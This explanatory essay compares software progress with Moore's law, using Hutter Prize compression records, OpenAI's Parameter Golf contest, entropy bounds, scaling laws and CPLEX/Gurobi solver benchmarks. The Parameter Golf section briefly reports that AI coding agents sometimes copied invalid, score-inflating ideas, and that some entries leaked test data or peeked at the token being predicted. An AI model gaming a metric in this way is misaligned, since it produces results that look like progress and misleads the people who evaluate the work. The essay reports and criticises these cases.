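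Ivanov's much larger step probably came from adding a Transformer to the 2024 program. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and it predicts the next piece of text by weighing all the earlier pieces in view. The prize's organisers had long known that Transformers could compress Wikipedia very well, but considered them too slow for the prize's limits. Storing a trained network in the archive would take up too many bytes, so the compressor usually starts with an untrained one. It uses the network's predictions to encode a stretch of text, then trains the network on that text before moving on. The decompressor repeats the same training, so the archive doesn't need to contain the network.

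The evidence that Ivanov combined a Transformer with hand-built models is indirect. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a compressor that uses a Transformer as its only predictor. The compressor's first version, at 105.98 million bytes, ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark on 7 September. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports that by 19 November a slightly improved version was thirteenth, and that all twelve programs above it combined a Transformer with hand-built models. Ivanov's program is small enough to be one of the twelve, and the T in its name could stand for Transformer.

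A rule change doesn't seem to explain the step. In August 2026 the organisers were testing a tool that checks entries automatically, but Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, told contestants that it was not a new rule. Generous hardware doesn't explain the step either, because Ivanov won under the prize's limits with a smaller file than the two best results in May 2026 on Mahoney's benchmark, which has no limits on time, memory or GPUs. Those results were 107.3 million bytes, from NNCP running on a GPU, and 108.2 million, from a version of cmix that used 31 GB of memory and ran for a week.

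The time limit on the Intel test laptop is 49 hours when calculated from its single-core score, but 15 hours when calculated from its four-core score. Bowery's tool uses the single-core score, so an entry might be able to run on several cores for the full 49 hours. If the 2026 entries began to do this, part of the gain would come from extra computation.

### Does one large step break the trend?

Ivanov's improvement would have taken nearly eight years at 1 percent a year. It accounts for half of the total saved on enwik9 since July 2019 and doubles the average over those seven years to 2.1 percent a year, the same as the Calgary corpus's average from 1997 to 2010. An average that depends so much on one entry is a poor basis for a forecast. The Calgary record also sped up after a new method arrived, and then nearly stalled.

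Ivanov's award was still the latest at the end of October 2026, but the improvement doesn't look isolated. By November, Mahoney's benchmark listed a hybrid called cmix-neif 2.0 at 89.35 million bytes, 11 percent below Ivanov's result. It ran for 49 hours on four processor cores, so whether it would qualify for the prize depends on how the organisers count cores. He's program needed more than a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs to produce a file 18 percent larger than cmix-neif's. The hand-built models evidently still capture patterns in Wikipedia's text that a Transformer is slow to learn from scratch.

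These results show that the record could still be cut by at least 19 percent in September 2024, so closeness to the entropy floor does not explain why it had been falling by only 1 percent a year. The slow decline reflected the methods in use at the time, and a record of this kind can look close to its limit shortly before a new method arrives. This fits Kurzweil's succession of S-curves better than anything on the Calgary corpus after 2005, though it took about twenty years to get from one steep stretch to the next.

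Measured in bytes, progress is still far slower than Moore's law. Even at the pace from September 2024 to July 2026, the fastest in the history of enwik9 awards, the compressed file would take 13 years to halve. Effort was also growing. Bowery mentioned a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries, so progress per entry may well have slowed even as the record fell faster. He didn't explain the increase, but another contest earlier that year suggests a reason.

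### Parameter Golf

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a contest called Parameter Golf. Entrants had ten minutes to train a language model on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB. Everyone used the same collection of web text, FineWeb. Models were scored in bits per byte, calculated from their predicted probabilities as for a compressor, on a part of FineWeb they were not supposed to have seen in training. Testing on unseen text removes much of the worry about tuning, since a model can't do well just by storing the peculiarities of its training file.

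OpenAI supplied a baseline model that scored 1.22. Six weeks later the best valid entry scored 1.0565, 14 percent lower. That score comes from *Parameter Golf*, a detailed blog post about the contest. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* gives the baseline but not the winning score, though it states that the company reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard.

The gain came from dozens of changes, and several of them were ways of getting more out of 16 MB:

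- Contestants stored most weights with six or seven bits each. To limit the damage from rounding one weight, they adjusted the others in the same layer to compensate.
- The final model ran three of its eleven layers three times over, which gave it 17 processing steps for the storage cost of 11. Because this made training slower, the repetition began only after about three and a half of the ten minutes.
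- The baseline's successors had spent separate vocabulary entries on "the", "The" and "THE". A later version kept one entry and marked capitals with special symbols, which freed space for other words.

The blog post describes the improvement as purely algorithmic, with no change in hardware or data. That is right for the training, but some of the gain came from computation during scoring that the rules had always allowed and the baseline left unused, as with the first step on enwik9. Contestants had ten minutes for scoring, which the baseline used only to make predictions. The final model spent about eight of those minutes learning from documents it had already scored, which helped it predict later ones.

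### Scores that were too good

Several entries claimed far more than 14 percent. The most extreme scores, between 0.8 and 1.0, came from combining the language model with PPM, the method of the early Calgary winners. These scores depended on an error in converting probabilities for whole tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities for single bytes. If a two-byte token had a probability of 1/4, the conversion gave each of its bytes a probability of 1/2, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if four such tokens each start with a different letter, the four first letters get a probability of 1/2 each, which adds up to 2 instead of 1. No real compressor could turn such predictions into a file of the claimed size. With the arithmetic corrected, PPM gave no gain over the language model alone.

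This seems to conflict with the success of hybrids on Wikipedia. The likely reason for the difference is that a model in Parameter Golf has finished training before the test begins, and already predicts well the same passages that PPM does. A Transformer in the Hutter Prize starts with almost no training, and simpler models can help it most while it is still learning.

Another group of entries used simple word statistics to raise the probability of likely continuations. Some of these programs used the token they were about to predict to decide whether to apply the adjustment. Participants settled on four explicit rules only during the contest. Under these rules, a prediction may depend only on earlier text, probabilities must add up to 1, a model must score a passage before learning from it, and it may score each passage only once.

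On the last day, a less obvious error produced scores of 1.047 and 1.043, well below the previous best of 1.0576. Many contestants had copied a data-preparation script whose default setting put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training set, and most of them didn't know it. After the organisers excluded these entries, one more valid submission beat 1.0576 by about 0.001 and became the final record. The leak had lowered scores by about ten times as much as that final improvement. The Hutter Prize's design avoids both kinds of error, because an entry has to reproduce the file exactly and is scored by its size in bytes.

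### Six weeks against twenty years

Parameter Golf's fall of 14 percent in six weeks is much faster than 1 percent a year, partly because the contest was new. Rhatushnyak, mostly by himself, cut the compressed size of enwik8 by 6.8 percent in the first seven weeks of the Hutter Prize, and no comparable drop followed for almost twenty years. Parameter Golf started from a baseline that nobody had yet tried to beat under its limits, and it ended before progress had time to slow. Six weeks of results can't show whether progress is linear, exponential or slowing.

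Effort probably explains the rest of the difference. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents, programs that write and test code with little supervision. OpenAI found that many entries were small variations on the current leaders, and that agents sometimes copied invalid ideas because the scores looked good. Hundreds of entries sometimes arrived in a day, and the company built its own agent to sort them for human review. If coding agents also caused the thirtyfold rise in Hutter Prize entries, the results of both contests reflect a sudden increase in the amount of programming work available.

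Each entry in these contests runs within a fixed budget, so the results show, as the Calgary record could not, that better software alone still improves predictions, slowly in most years and occasionally in large steps. But the budget doesn't limit the computing used to develop an entry. Orav and Knoll sorted their articles with a neural network that exceeded the prize's limits, and entrants to Parameter Golf shared a million dollars' worth of sponsored computing time, which let them try many more ideas than each entry's budget of ten minutes on eight GPUs would suggest. As on the Calgary corpus, cheaper hardware can still speed up the search for better programs.

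## Theory: why each further saving costs more

Compression records fell slowly in most years, on files of very different sizes and under different rules. This may be because programmers improved their software slowly, or because compression gets harder as it gets better, in which case even rapid improvement in the software could produce small savings. Every text contains some unpredictable information, and the patterns that programs have not yet exploited take more and more computation to find.

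### The entropy floor

Suppose a source of text picks each letter at random from two options, with a 75% chance of the first. A compressor that uses these odds needs 0.415 bits for the common letter and 2 bits for the rare one, or 0.81 bits on average. A compressor that treats the letters as equally likely uses 1 bit for each. Better software can remove the excess 0.19 bits, but not the other 0.81, because the choice is random. This lowest possible average, reached by using the true probabilities, is called the entropy of the source.

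Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had people guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time, trying again until they got each one right. The alphabet was 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 characters, a reader got 79 right at the first attempt and needed more than five attempts for only eight. The list of how many attempts each character took (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on) contains as much information as the text, because an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover every character from it.

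The numbers put bounds on the entropy but don't determine it. Suppose a reader guesses three quarters of the letters correctly on the first attempt and the rest on the second. If the odds are three to one at every letter, the entropy is 0.81 bits, as above. But the reader would get the same score by being certain of half the letters and choosing between two equally likely candidates for the other half, in which case the entropy is only 0.5 bits. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that the reader gets on attempt *i*, Shannon's upper bound is −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ and his lower bound is Σ *i*(*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i*. In the example, these are 0.81 and 0.5 bits.

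For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the reader knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 percent of the time, and the upper and lower bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character. These figures are rough because there were so few samples. Shannon proved that both bounds can only fall as the reader sees more of the text, but his measured lower bound rose from 0.9 to 1.2 when the reader knew 14 letters instead of 13. The proof of the lower bound also assumes a perfect predictor, though Shannon thought that other slack in the calculation more than offset human errors.

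Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits from people's bets on the next letter (Cover and King), 1.46 from data compression (Teahan and Cleary), and 1.77 from string matching (Kontoyiannis). Mahoney thinks the betting figure is too high because people overestimate the chance of rare events. He played Shannon's game with models whose entropy he knew and arrived at about 1 bit, plus about 0.25 for punctuation and capital letters.

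Language models offer another way to estimate the floor. *LLMZip* (2023) divides the average number of bits a model needs per token by the average number of characters per token. The result is an upper bound on the floor, since imperfect predictions always require extra bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how the number of bits per character changes as the model sees more of the preceding text. Shannon had thought that it levels off after around 100 characters. On web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, while on poetry it did seem to level off. The web result is consistent with an old conjecture that the number of bits per character eventually falls to zero, although it falls much more slowly than the conjecture's original data suggested. The floor for long texts could therefore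 be well below 0.6 bits per character.

Shannon's range would put the compressed size of enwik9 between 75 and 162.5 million bytes. Many compressors have produced files smaller than the upper figure, but a quarter of enwik9 is markup and tables, which his readers never had to guess. The Hutter Prize's FAQ page gives 75 million bytes as what people might achieve and says that computers may one day do better.

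### The shortest program for one file

The entropy floor is an average over everything a source might produce, but a compression contest uses one fixed file. The limit for a single file is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it.

The two limits can be very far apart. The digits of π look random, so a predictor that relies only on how often digits follow one another needs about 3.3 bits per digit, but a short program can calculate as many digits as we like. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the password "foobar". That description fits on one line, but without the password the file looks like incompressible noise.

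No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every file. Suppose such a program existed. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all possible files in order and prints the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. The second program would be much shorter than a million bits, but it would print a file that, by definition, no program that short can print.

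Nobody knows how much further the Calgary corpus or enwik9 can be compressed. Each record is only an upper bound on the smallest possible size. Even a contestant who found the shortest possible program would have no general way to confirm it, and according to the Hutter Prize's FAQ page, nobody can prove an interesting lower bound either. The page gives the example that if the universe follows simple, computable rules, a program of a few kilobytes could in principle simulate all of it and pick out enwik9. Nobody could run such a program, so the practical limit depends on how much computation is allowed.

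### How the cost grows near the floor

Researchers often describe the relation between computation and prediction with a formula of this kind, called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is the computation used, L(C) is the resulting number of bits per character, and E is the floor. A is the excess over the floor when C equals one unit, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the excess shrinks as computation grows.

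For example, if *a* = 0.05, doubling the computation multiplies the excess by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which removes 3.4 percent of it. Halving the excess takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much computation. If a compressor needs 1.5 bits per character and the floor is 1 bit, the next doubling saves 0.017 bits per character, which shrinks the compressed file by 1.1 percent. If computation doubles every two years, as under Moore's law, the file shrinks by about 0.6 percent in the first year and by slightly less each year after that.

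Better software can have the same effect as a faster computer. If a new program needs half as much computation as the old one to do the same work, the file shrinks as though C had doubled. By this formula, exponential progress in software, with efficiency doubling every two years, would also reduce the record file size by only 0.6 percent a year.

The example shows how this could happen, but it was not fitted to the Calgary files. Nobody knows the floor for those files, and the early winners left most of their computing time unused. Results from a real compressor suggest that an exponent of 0.05 is plausible. In *NNCP v2*, Bellard (2021) ran two Transformers on the same graphics card, one with 56 million parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and one with 187 million. The larger model took 1.7 times as long, and its compressed version of enwik9 was only 1.7 percent smaller.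 This implies an exponent of about 0.03 if the floor is zero and about 0.10 if the floor is 75 million bytes. Two measurements can't confirm the formula, and running time probably understates the extra arithmetic in the larger model, so the exponent per operation may be lower.

The exponents may be so small partly because models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short stretches of text soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long stretches kept improving slowly. Spelling and common phrases turn up everywhere, so a model sees many examples of them. A connection between two words a thousand characters apart is rarer and weaker, and learning it saves very little on average.

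AI companies have responded by using far more resources. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* describes modern AI as improving through huge models, huge collections of text and large amounts of specialised hardware, with big models beating smaller, cleverer ones. We should expect roughly this if the exponent is small, because a company can buy a thousand times more computation much sooner than its researchers can make a program a thousand times more efficient.

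### What a smaller file costs in time

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks more than 200 programs by their compressed size for enwik9, with the decompressor included. Five of them illustrate the trade between size and time. The last column divides the extra running time by the number of megabytes saved, compared with the program in the row above:

| Program | Size (million bytes) | Nanoseconds per byte | Time for enwik9 | Memory (MB) | Extra time per megabyte saved |
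| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 323 | 101 | 1.7 minutes | 1.6 | |
| bzip2 | 254 | 379 | 6 minutes | 8 | 4 seconds |
| ppmonstr | 157 | 3,574 | 1 hour | 1,700 | 33 seconds |
| paq8hp12any | 132 | 37,660 | 10.5 hours | 1,850 | 23 minutes |
| cmix v21 | 108 | 622,949 | 7.2 days | 30,950 | 6.7 hours |

The extra time needed to save another megabyte rises about six-thousandfold from the second row to the last. This is partly because the later programs are already slower, but the saving from each doubling of the time also falls, from 36 million bytes between gzip and bzip2 to 6 million between paq8hp12any and cmix.

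Different people ran these programs on different computers, so Mahoney warns that timings may vary widely. The paq8hp12any result comes from a 2.8 GHz Core i7 930 in 2010 and the cmix result from a much newer Core i7-7700K. The last step therefore took even more computation than the times in the table indicate.

Even so, these programs did better than an exponent of 0.05 would imply. If the floor is 75 million bytes, the exponent from gzip to cmix is about 0.23, so each doubling of the time removed about 15 percent of the excess. The exponent is higher because the two programs use different methods. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and a week of computation wouldn't improve its results. Programmers had to invent methods that could use extra time to make better predictions, so some of the improvement in the table is due to new ideas.

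There is no natural way to combine the two columns, bytes and seconds, into one score. The Hutter Prize's FAQ mentions a theoretical rule that adds one bit to the size whenever the running time doubles. Under that rule, taking a week longer than gzip would add 13 bits to cmix's size, less than two bytes. The organisers consider this much too lenient to be practical, so they use a fixed time limit.

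### The same size in less time

If we hold the compressed size fixed instead, the same benchmark shows much larger improvements. A program called slim 23d compresses enwik9 to 159.8 million bytes at 5,232 nanoseconds per byte. Another, bsc-m03, reaches 160.4 million bytes at 160 nanoseconds per byte, making it 33 times faster for nearly the same size.

Slim uses prediction by partial matching, like the early Calgary winners. Bsc-m03 uses the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which sorts the characters of a text by their contexts. This puts characters from similar contexts next to each other, so a fairly simple model can predict them well. The sort needs a lot of memory, and bsc-m03 uses 13,000 MB compared with slim's 1,700 MB. But memory alone doesn't explain the speed, because a third program, nanozipltcb, uses the same transform with 3,350 MB and takes 64 nanoseconds per byte for a file about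 1 percent larger.

Hardware probably explains more of the difference. Bsc-m03 ran on a processor overclocked to 5 GHz with fast memory, while slim's time probably comes from a computer of Mahoney's that was already old in 2009. A fairer comparison is between epm, which uses partial matching, and mcomp, which uses the transform. Both compress enwik9 to about 175 million bytes. Mahoney timed mcomp on a laptop he describes as about as fast as his older computer, the likely source of epm's time. Mcomp took 473 nanoseconds per byte and epm took 3,179, so the transform was nearly seven times faster on similar hardware, though it used twice the memory. We can't calculate a growth rate from either pair without knowing when each method first reached that level of performance.

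For Bellard's nncp, we have dated results for two versions on the same graphics card. Version 2.1, from February 2021, compressed enwik9 to 112.3 million bytes at 508,332 nanoseconds per byte. Version 3, released eleven weeks later, took 161,812 nanoseconds per byte. Mahoney credits the speedup to better algorithms, and the new version also supported recent Nvidia cards. The compressed file shrank by less than 2 percent, so its size reflects little of the improvement.

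### Why contests charge for learned knowledge

A person guessing the next letter of a text can draw on a great deal of earlier reading, but a program in a compression contest can't contain much prior knowledge because the decompressor's size counts towards the score. The Hutter Prize's FAQ page explains the score as the length of the model's description plus the length of the file encoded with that model's help. Hand-written programs add little to this total, since a typical decompressor takes less than 100 KB, or 0.01 percent of enwik9. A trained neural network can add much more because all of its weights count.

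*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates how much text a larger network must compress before it saves more space than its extra weights take up. Suppose the weights take up an extra terabyte and the network's predictions save 0.01 bits on every byte of text. That is 0.00125 bytes saved per byte, so the network reduces the total size only after 800 terabytes of text. On enwik9, the same improvement saves 1.25 million bytes, so the additional weights must take up less than 1.25 MB. A language model of several hundred gigabytes is more than a hundred thousand times too large.

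The organisers defend the rule as a protection against memorised answers. Without it, an entrant could hide the test file in a network's weights, and a network trained on text from the internet has probably seen Wikipedia anyway. They suspect that some large networks appear to beat the contest's records only because of this. They also see no need for a shared library of background knowledge, since a good program should be able to extract that knowledge from enwik9 itself. If it couldn't, they argue, the file would be too small a sample of human knowledge and should be replaced with a larger one.

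*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* accepts that the rule prevents cheating but objects that it ignores the time needed to learn everything again. A tiny program that could eventually discover the same patterns as a large network is useless if it takes far too long. The essay proposes preventing cheating by letting contestants train on anything they like, then testing their entries on changes made to Wikipedia after training, which no network could already contain.

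That would deal with memorisation, but it would make the contest a worse measure of software progress. Weights store the results of earlier computation, often done on much more powerful hardware. The proposal limits the computation used for prediction but not for training, so a company with a bigger data centre could win with the same algorithms. The existing rule counts weights toward the compressed size, which makes entrants do nearly all of the learning within the time limit and keeps the effect of hardware fairly small.

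### Networks that start from nothing and networks that don't

Nncp trains its network during compression and again during decompression, so the archive doesn't have to include the weights. This satisfies the size rule, though nncp still breaks the prize's ban on graphics cards. Its large model has 187 million weights, which at two bytes each would add 374 MB to the archive, more than three times the compressed size of enwik9. Bellard found that the network learned too little from a single pass through the text, so the program stops every 500,000 symbols and retrains on the previous 10 million. It therefore trains on most of the text about twenty times, which takes about six days for enwik9.

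Nncp version 2 needed 1.20 bits per byte for enwik8, while *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the upper bound for the same file at 0.99, based on the best language models of the time. Bellard says such scores aren't comparable with his. His score covers the whole file, including the beginning, when the network has learned almost nothing, while language-model researchers usually train on one part of a file and report the score on another. He adds that they don't count the model's weights.

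Compressing text with a language model, without counting the model's size, has since come to need much less computing power. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built on a small language model with 135 million weights, which runs on an old consumer graphics card. The paper reports 0.94 bits per byte on enwik8, compared with 1.17 for cmix. The archive takes 11.7 million bytes, but the weights take about 500 million more. Under the contest's rules, which count the weights, the total would be more than five times the original 100 million bytes of enwik8.

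Prior knowledge matters most for short files. On *Alice in Wonderland*, which is about 150 KB, Tacconelli reports 0.92 bits per byte for Nacrith and 1.63 for cmix. He quotes 3.96 for nncp, which is worse than gzip's 2.85 because nncp's network starts untrained and can't learn English from one short book.

However, Nacrith's language model was almost certainly trained on both *Alice* and Wikipedia, as Tacconelli acknowledges. Because of this overlap, called contamination, a low score may show only that the model has memorised the text. To check, he compressed a technical report that the British government published in October 2025, a year after the language model's release. Nacrith reduced it to 0.72 bits per byte and cmix to 1.15, so memorising the test file can't explain most of Nacrith's advantage.

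This test used only one document, and Tacconelli took the measurements himself. That document belongs to a series, so the model's training data may include similar wording from earlier editions. A broader test would use many new documents by different kinds of authors. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss Nacrith's lead as contamination. General knowledge of English should help in compressing any new English text.

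### How much of the slow progress the floor explains

The cmix program lets us test the theory with hardware and running time nearly fixed. Between November 2017 and September 2024, its author, Byron Knoll, reduced the compressed size of enwik9 from 119.2 to 108.2 million bytes, or 1.4 percent a year. According to Mahoney's benchmark, both versions took a little over a week on the same type of processor.

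If the floor is 75 million bytes, the excess shrank by about 4 percent a year. That is three times the rate for the whole file, but at that pace the excess would still take about 17 years to halve. Subtracting a plausible floor therefore isn't enough to turn this record into something like Moore's law. For that we also need the claim that each saving takes a large increase in computation, and the result depends heavily on the exponent:

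| Exponent | Where it comes from | Implied doubling time of cmix's efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | the illustration above | 10 months |
| 0.10 | nncp's two models, with a floor of 75 million bytes | 20 months |
| 0.23 | gzip to cmix, with the same floor | nearly 4 years |

With the first exponent, the software improved much faster than Moore's law, and with the last it improved at about half the speed. The last exponent is probably too high for this purpose because it mixes the effects of new methods and extra running time. Running one version of cmix with several time budgets could give a better value. Even then, some of the gain would be specific to this file, because the 2021 version began to reorder Wikipedia's articles.

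The theory also does little to explain how long better methods took to arrive. Nacrith compressed the British government report to 0.43 fewer bits per byte than cmix, so cmix used at least that many more than necessary. The entropy floor accounts for none of this excess. Most of it probably arose because cmix lacked knowledge of English that it could not learn from one document, and it reflects the contest rules as much as any lack of progress in software.

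Some of the excess in other programs comes from ordinary design flaws. FineZip, an earlier compressor, used the same language model as Nacrith but needed 0.98 bits per byte for the report. Nacrith's better engineering around that model reduced the compressed size by 26 percent. Tacconelli attributes much of his improvement to fixing a rounding problem. A common way of coding the predictions divides all the probability into 65,536 slots, and each of the model's 49,152 tokens has to get at least one, which leaves only a quarter of the slots for expressing the model's predictions. With about 16.8 million slots, the compressed size of the first megabyte of enwik8 fell from 1.82 to 1.30 bits per byte, without a millionfold increase in computation.

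Hutter wrote on the Hutter Prize's FAQ page that he realistically expected gains of at most 1 percent a year for the next twenty years or so, though he allowed for a sudden breakthrough of 20 percent. His forecast looks too cautious after the large gain of July 2026. A scaling law describes how a given method improves with more computation, so it can't be used to predict when someone will find a better method.

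Whether the remaining gap counts against software depends on what we want from it. A user who pays for storage cares about bytes rather than computation, and Mahoney did too. His *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* took 1.3 bits per character as the human level for simplified English, while the best program of 1999 needed 1.87. Someone waiting for machines to reach the human level cares about the number of bits still to be saved, so rapid gains in efficiency help little if each one closes only a few percent of the gap.

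Equal savings in bits may not be equal steps towards intelligence. Mahoney tested compressors on a novel in which he had swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases. Swapping words leaves the spelling intact but damages the grammar, and swapping phrases mainly damages the meaning. The better compressors lost more from the changes to grammar and meaning, which suggests that they relied on more than spelling. If saving the last few hundredths of a bit depends on understanding the text, it could represent more progress towards intelligence than saving the first whole bit, which comes mostly from common letters and short words. A straight-line fall in compressed size would then understate progress towards AI, but there is no agreed way to convert bytes saved into such progress.

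## Controlled comparisons: old and new programs on the same machine

Knoll's cmix records are nearly a controlled experiment, since the type of processor and the running time hardly changed. Researchers in other fields have deliberately run such experiments, timing programs from different years on one computer with the same set of problems, so a faster processor can't explain the difference. A program that becomes *k* times faster over *n* years has improved by an average of k^(1/n) − 1 a year. A hundredfold gain in ten years, for example, is 58 percent a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, works out to 41 percent a year.

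### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a report that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published in December 2010. Its example, supplied by the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel, is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, an improvement by a factor of 43 million. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

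The *New York Times* covered the report in March 2011. According to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a University of Washington news item, the co-chair of the report's working group told the newspaper that better algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial". On 8 March, three months before Mahoney and Goertzel's exchange, The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeated the figures on Kurzweil's website.

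The production-planning problem was a linear program, meaning the task was to find the cheapest combination of quantities that satisfies a list of constraints. Grötschel's *Optimization and OR* (2024) gives a toy example in which potatoes and beans cost one unit each. A potato supplies two units of protein and one of carbohydrate, and a bean supplies the reverse. The cheapest diet that supplies three units of each nutrient is one potato and one bean. The production-planning problem had 1,584,000 quantities to choose and 401,640 constraints.

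Grötschel's numbers match a test by Robert Bixby, who created CPLEX, a leading commercial program for such problems (a "solver"). In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days (Bixby 2017, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The speed-up from the 1988 version to the 2003 version was 43,500-fold, or 104 percent a year. The 82 years appear to have been calculated, since 29.8 days multiplied by the hardware factor of 1,000 is 81.6 years.

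The software factor was actually measured, but on only one problem, which was unusually favourable. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarises Bixby's wider tests. Across 677 linear programs, the average speed-up from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3, or 23 percent a year. This average is a geometric mean, so a 100-fold speed-up on one problem and none on another would average 10. Models with more than 500,000 constraints sped up more than twentyfold. The production-planning problem was nearly that large, and it sped up 91-fold from 1997 to 2003. Progress then slowed, and in his 2017 slides Bixby reports little improvement in linear programming since 2004.

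"Algorithms" is also a generous word for what improved, because the 43,500 figure probably reflects better engineering of an old idea more than new theory. In the 2015 edition of *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby notes that the winning method was George Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm, which dates from 1947. The ellipsoid method has a mathematical guarantee that the simplex method lacks, but it never performed well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023).

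### Whole numbers and the backlog of 1998

Many practical problems require whole-number answers, such as how many trucks to send, and this makes them much harder to solve. The standard method, branch and bound, first solves the problem without this requirement. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into a version with at most three trucks and a version with at least four, and solves both. It repeats this whenever an answer includes a fraction, and abandons any branch that can't produce a better whole-number answer than the best found so far. The number of branches can grow enormously.

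Solvers can shrink this search by adding constraints called cutting planes, which rule out fractions without ruling out any whole-number answer. For example, if 2x + 2y is at most 1, then x + y is at most one half, which for whole numbers means at most 0. Bixby describes a customer's model with just 51 variables that contained a constraint of this kind. Branch and bound had made no progress on it after 32 million branches and 1.4 days, and would never have finished. A solver that recognizes the constraint does finish, so the speed-up is infinite.

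The number of branches a solver explores is a measure of software progress that doesn't depend on hardware. On one supply-chain model, the 1997 version of CPLEX explored 489,870 branches, and the 2007 version explored 12.

For whole-number problems in general, Bixby reports a 29,530-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2008, or 83 percent a year, from tests on a library of 1,852 real problems. Grötschel's other figure, a factor of 30,000, comes from this result. But Koch and colleagues also cite Andrea Lodi, who compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 problems and found a speed-up of only 67.9-fold on average, or 30 percent a year.

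Two differences in method probably explain most of this gap. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved just 15 percent of the problems in that time, compared with 67 percent for the 2007 version. A problem that would have taken the old solver a century counts as 30,000 seconds, so the speed-up on it looks much smaller than it was. Bixby instead compared each version with the next and multiplied the gains. The time limit distorts this method less, but the method can exaggerate the total gain. Suppose version 1 solves problem A in 1,000 seconds and can't solve B. Version 2 solves A in one second and B in 1,000, and version 3 solves B in one second too. If each comparison uses only the problem that the older version solves slowly, both steps are thousandfold gains and their product is a million, although no millionfold gain was measured on either problem. Bixby's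 slides don't specify which problems counted at each step, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between Lodi's and his.

Bixby later continued the series with Gurobi, a solver from a company he co-founded. The estimates for this period are inconsistent. His 2015 slides put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 6.0 at a factor of 27.6, but his 2017 slides put it at 17.6. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a total gain of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015, while Bixby's slides that year gave over 1.1 million. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the head of a solver company designed this benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains, though it considers the estimate conservative because of the time limit.

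By 2023 the total had reached 6.4 million, according to Grötschel's lecture. That implies a further gain of about 218-fold since 2008, or 43 percent a year. So even in the series most favourable to software, the yearly rate has fallen by about half, to roughly the pace of Moore's law.

The long series also hides a burst of progress in the middle. From 1975 to 1998, commercial solvers relied on branch and bound, although mathematicians had been publishing work on cutting planes since the 1950s. In 1998, CPLEX adopted many of these ideas at once, and Bixby's chart says that it "mined" the theoretical backlog that year. In direct comparisons that Koch and colleagues cite, CPLEX became about 12 times faster across 758 problems from 1997 to 2002, or 64 percent a year. Over the next ten years, it became 4.7 times faster on a larger set, or 17 percent a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency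 of Neural Networks* attributes part of the series' smoothness to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. On a single problem, most of the progress may come in one release, when the solver adds the technique that the problem requires.

### Problems the old solvers never finished

Koch and colleagues ran the most careful of these tests. They ran three commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 and five from 2017 to 2020 on the same eight-core desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, because which solver is fastest varies a lot from problem to problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about nine times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for whole-number problems. Over twenty years, those speedups average 12 percent and 22 percent a year.

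Old code ran about 20 times slower on a Pentium III from around 2000 than on the new desktop. Hardware therefore improved by about 16 percent a year for this kind of work, well below the rate of Moore's law. Software contributed more than hardware to progress on whole-number problems, but less to progress on linear programs.

The 50-fold speedup overstates the reduction in computation, because the new solvers could use all eight cores and the old ones generally used only one. Koch and colleagues kept whichever run was faster. Using eight cores is a real improvement in software, and users get their answers sooner, but part of the speedup comes from doing more computation at once.

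The factor of 50 leaves out the result that Koch and colleagues consider most impressive. Of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark called MIPLIB 2017, there were 149 that no old solver could finish within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those same problems. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of at least 830, but the actual figure is unknown because the old solvers might have needed much longer than a day.

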